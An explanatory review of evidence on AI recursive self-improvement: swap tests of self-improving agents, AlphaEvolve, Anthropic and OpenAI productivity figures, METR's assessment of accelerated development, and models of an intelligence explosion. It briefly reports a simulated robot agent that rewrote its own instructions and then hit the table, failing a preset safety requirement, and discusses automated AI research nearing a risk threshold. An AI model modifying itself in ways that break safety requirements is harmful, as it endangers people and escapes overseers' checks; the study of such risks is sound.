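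To tell whether an agent is becoming a better improver, researchers have to give an old improver and a new one the same starting agent and the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test, and the ignition test is an example. A plot of scores over time can't show whether the improver is getting better. Gains may shrink despite a better improver because the tasks are nearly solved, or grow because an unchanged improver has reached an agent with flaws that are easy to fix.

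Few studies run a controlled test of whether a self-improved agent is better at improving agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later version from identical starting points with matched budgets.

One of the four, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), got a positive result. Its improver decides when to change an agent's training data, scaffold or weights, and another agent revises the instructions that guide those decisions. Starting from the same system, the revised improver added 7.2 points, while the original added 4.9. This is evidence that a system can become better at improving agents, but not that the process accelerates. The recursion also stops at the agent that revises the improver, because that agent never changes.

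Other results are mixed. In STOP, an earlier system that applies a code-improving program to itself, the improved program helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), a simulated robot's agent rewrote both its own instructions and the method for writing them. The new method's instructions scored higher on new tasks, but as in the ignition test, three runs per method were too few to be conclusive. The new instructions also led the robot to hit the table in two test episodes, while the old method's instructions caused no collisions, so the new method failed a safety requirement that Yang and Xu had set in advance.

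### What a decisive test would need

The most obvious need is more runs. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.01, it would take about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between them. If each 50-step run takes about four days, as the pace of the main run suggests, those 32 runs would take roughly 128 days in total, though they could run in parallel. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs. Srikanth and colleagues describe even a modest extension of their test as prohibitively expensive.

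Each run's final agent would also need testing on outside benchmarks, because the outer agent that seems better might just overfit the selection tasks more. The tasks should be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and researchers should decide beforehand whether they are measuring the final result or the speed of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts it as recursive gain if a successor achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the new improver must produce a real gain, since it could beat the old one merely by doing less damage.

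Even a clear win for AIDE₄₇ would show only one step of improvement. To establish acceleration, researchers would have to have the winner produce a successor, then repeat the process and the swap test over several generations to see whether the advantage grows. They would also have to count all the resources used, including those spent on failed proposals and grading, because a process that gains twice as much per generation but uses four times the resources isn't becoming more efficient.

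## How far AI speeds up its own development at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Srikanth and colleagues lacked the resources for enough runs to settle the ignition test. The largest AI companies have far more compute than Weco, and they already use their models to help build new ones. Nobody can rerun a company's year without AI to measure the difference, so the evidence consists of savings on particular jobs, usage records, staff estimates and one outside investigation.

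### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, another program that scores candidates automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database, and language models write modified versions of them. The system compiles and scores the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. To avoid filling the database with near-copies, AlphaEvolve can keep separate populations of programs, or keep the best program of each type, such as short and long.

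The method resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve edits programs for other tasks rather than its own scaffold. One of these tasks was assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, any idle processors it has go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs that, according to Google DeepMind, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

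AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the chips handle in smaller tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the tile size, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Running 23% faster reduces the operation's time by $1 - 1/1.23 \approx 19\%$, so it must have taken up only about 5% of total training time.

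Cutting training time by 1% saves Google a lot of money, but it is a small step towards recursive self-improvement. Ten such cuts would reduce training time by less than 10%, and training a model faster doesn't make it better at finding the next saving.

The 2026 work on encryption applied AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data using Google's TPU chips. Projects like this still need a lot of human work. Users usually have to supply the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, and it can be hard to write one that rewards the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the system's goals before it found valid solutions.

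### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

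| Company and date | Figure | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% of merged lines of code | Who had the ideas, and whether the lines were useful |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | A typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024 | Quality, and any work other than coding |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The median of 130 research staff estimated that AI let them produce 4 times as much | Actual output |
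| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour | Whether the agents succeeded |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high | Whether the experiments were useful |

The 80% figure is fairly conservative because it counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and some of the rest came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. But the share of code is a poor guide to the speed of research, because an engineer may spend an hour deciding what to build and a minute asking Claude to build it.

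Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects the fourfold staff estimate to be somewhat too high as well. METR (2026), which has run a similar survey, warns that people find it hard to answer such complex quantitative questions accurately.

The figure of 3.1 workdays counts an eight-hour run by an OpenAI agent the same whether it succeeds or fails. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. The number of experiments rose alongside the use of agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew, which would have led to more experiments anyway. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the tokens OpenAI's agents write. This fits the company's statement that people still set its research priorities, but tokens are a crude measure of planning because a decision to abandon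 a project can fit in one sentence.

Anthropic has also run tests with fixed goals, including one in which Claude has to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these aren't speedups of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code in this test evidently left much more room than Google's production code did.

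In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about \$18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

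### The bottleneck calculation

A company can speed up most of its work enormously and still move only a few times faster. Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, then

$$S = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} = \frac{1}{0.28} \approx 3.6$$

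Making the same 80% of the work a hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup to only about 4.8 times, and no further acceleration of that share could raise it above 5. Extending the tenfold speedup to 95% of the work would raise it to about 6.9. The overall speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of the work still moves at human speed.

The remaining human work can also grow. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. If the extra code made the human work in the example take 50% longer, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to about 2.6. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, so people still have a lot to check.

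The formula treats the mix of work as fixed, so it somewhat underestimates the speedup. If coding takes almost no time, researchers can try ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. But this only works if there is enough compute to run all ten.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, rather than measure inputs such as lines of code or hours of agent time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied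 free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

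When unreleased internal models are included, the data no longer fit the account that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that account.

A faster pace of development doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

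Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark index, but have to trust METR's judgement of the rest. Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

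In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's figures for how much AI speeds up its work are smaller when they measure progress more directly. Engineers merged eight times as much code, researchers thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. The figures come from different months and groups of staff, but one would expect this pattern if bottlenecks offset much of the gain.

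### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Applied to today's AI companies, the argument has three premises:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. More of this research makes AI more capable.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by enough to outrun the rising difficulty of further progress and the shortage of compute.

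The first two could be true without an explosion, because AI might do all the research and keep improving at a steady or falling pace.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave different forecasts of AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel gave up an earlier view that superintelligence was most of a decade away, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

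### Can AI do the research?

A major reason for Patel's change of mind was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Patel expects similar progress in AI research. Much of the technical work is well within current models' reach. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

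The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

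The more serious doubt concerns work that nobody can check automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models did much better at choosing experiments, which also takes judgement. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 recruited experts. Each designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separates judgement from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December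 2025. The tasks came with a goal, though, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Anthropic tested a similar kind of judgement with records of its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

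Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, test whether models can find real improvements across AI development. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model's architecture. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and a model's result on a hidden test is the share of the gap it closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the result is

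$$\frac{74 - 11}{100 - 11} \approx 71\%$$

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. But the low scores are hard to interpret because the best possible score may be a perfect one that no human researcher could reach either.

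Benchmarks may also overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how agents perform for their own staff. For the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, estimates based on the models' benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

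Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this gap. A benchmark task includes everything needed to solve it, while a researcher may leave out much of the background or ask for something impossible. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from a general index, not direct measurements of time horizons. But a system that did research without human help would have to cope with vague and impossible tasks, so the gap is still evidence against the first premise.

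### Does more research make AI more capable?

Anthropic argues that AI does speed up its own development, because few advances in AI depend on a brilliant idea. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If Claude can do most of this, people can spend their time choosing what to pursue, and each of them can direct much more work.

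METR's estimate is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, but it covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI analysed several measures of AI progress and found acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because results can be checked automatically. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

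Progress could still satisfy the second premise only in part. AI could help researchers build more training tasks with automatic checks, and the next models would do better on such tasks. They would write better code, and the cycle would continue, but they might still be poor at judging which research is worthwhile. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data may not produce this judgement, and that it could take a new idea as important as the transformer. It thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. That is reasonable evidence about the measured abilities, but the concern is about research judgement, which is hard to measure.

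More work on ideas also helps only if someone can test them. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### Do the gains outrun difficulty and compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven economists, works through simple models of AI speeding up AI research (described in METR, 2026). A simplified model of this kind shows what the third premise requires.

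Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let $A$ be how much useful work AI gets out of each chip, and $E$ the total research done so far, with

$$A = E^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$ is the return on research. To double $A$, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so a low $r$ means that progress gets harder quickly. Doubling $A$ also speeds up research, because the same chips can run twice as much AI labour. But research needs experiments too, and these take up chips, so suppose that research speeds up only by a factor of $2^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is then

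$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{previous}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2^{\alpha}}$$

Progress accelerates only if this is below 1, which means that $\alpha r$ must be greater than 1.

Suppose $r = 1.5$ and the first doubling takes 12 months. If compute for experiments is no obstacle ($\alpha = 1$), the next two doublings take about 9.5 and 7.6 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If experiments hold research back so that $\alpha = 0.5$, they take about 13.5 and 15.1 months, and progress slows down. With $r = 0.8$, progress slows even when $\alpha = 1$. Two people could therefore agree on the first two premises and still disagree about whether an explosion will happen because of modest differences in these numbers.

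Nobody knows either number well. The doubling time of time horizons has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, as it would in the early stages of an explosion. But companies were also buying more chips and spending more on reinforcement learning over the same period, so the trend doesn't show what would happen with fixed compute. In the model, adding chips every year can keep progress fast even when $\alpha r$ is below 1, as long as the supply of chips and electricity keeps up.

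Erdil has argued in earlier work that research is limited by compute for experiments as well as by researchers' labour, which amounts to a low $\alpha$. An episode at OpenAI fits this view. In August 2026, the company restricted research on its model Astra for security reasons, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on such models fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had many more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, so AI that proposed more experiments would help only if those experiments were better.

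*TasteVal* replies to this objection. A model that needs less than half the compute the best expert uses to get an answer allows more research on the same chips, and if its choices keep improving, a chip shortage slows research less. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models first, although some methods that work at small scale fail at full size, as the safety agents' method did.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence for Patel's side, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A doubled pace could also be a one-time gain from using coding agents. If so, Anthropic's models would keep improving about twice as fast as before, whereas an explosion would require the pace to double again, and then again in less time.
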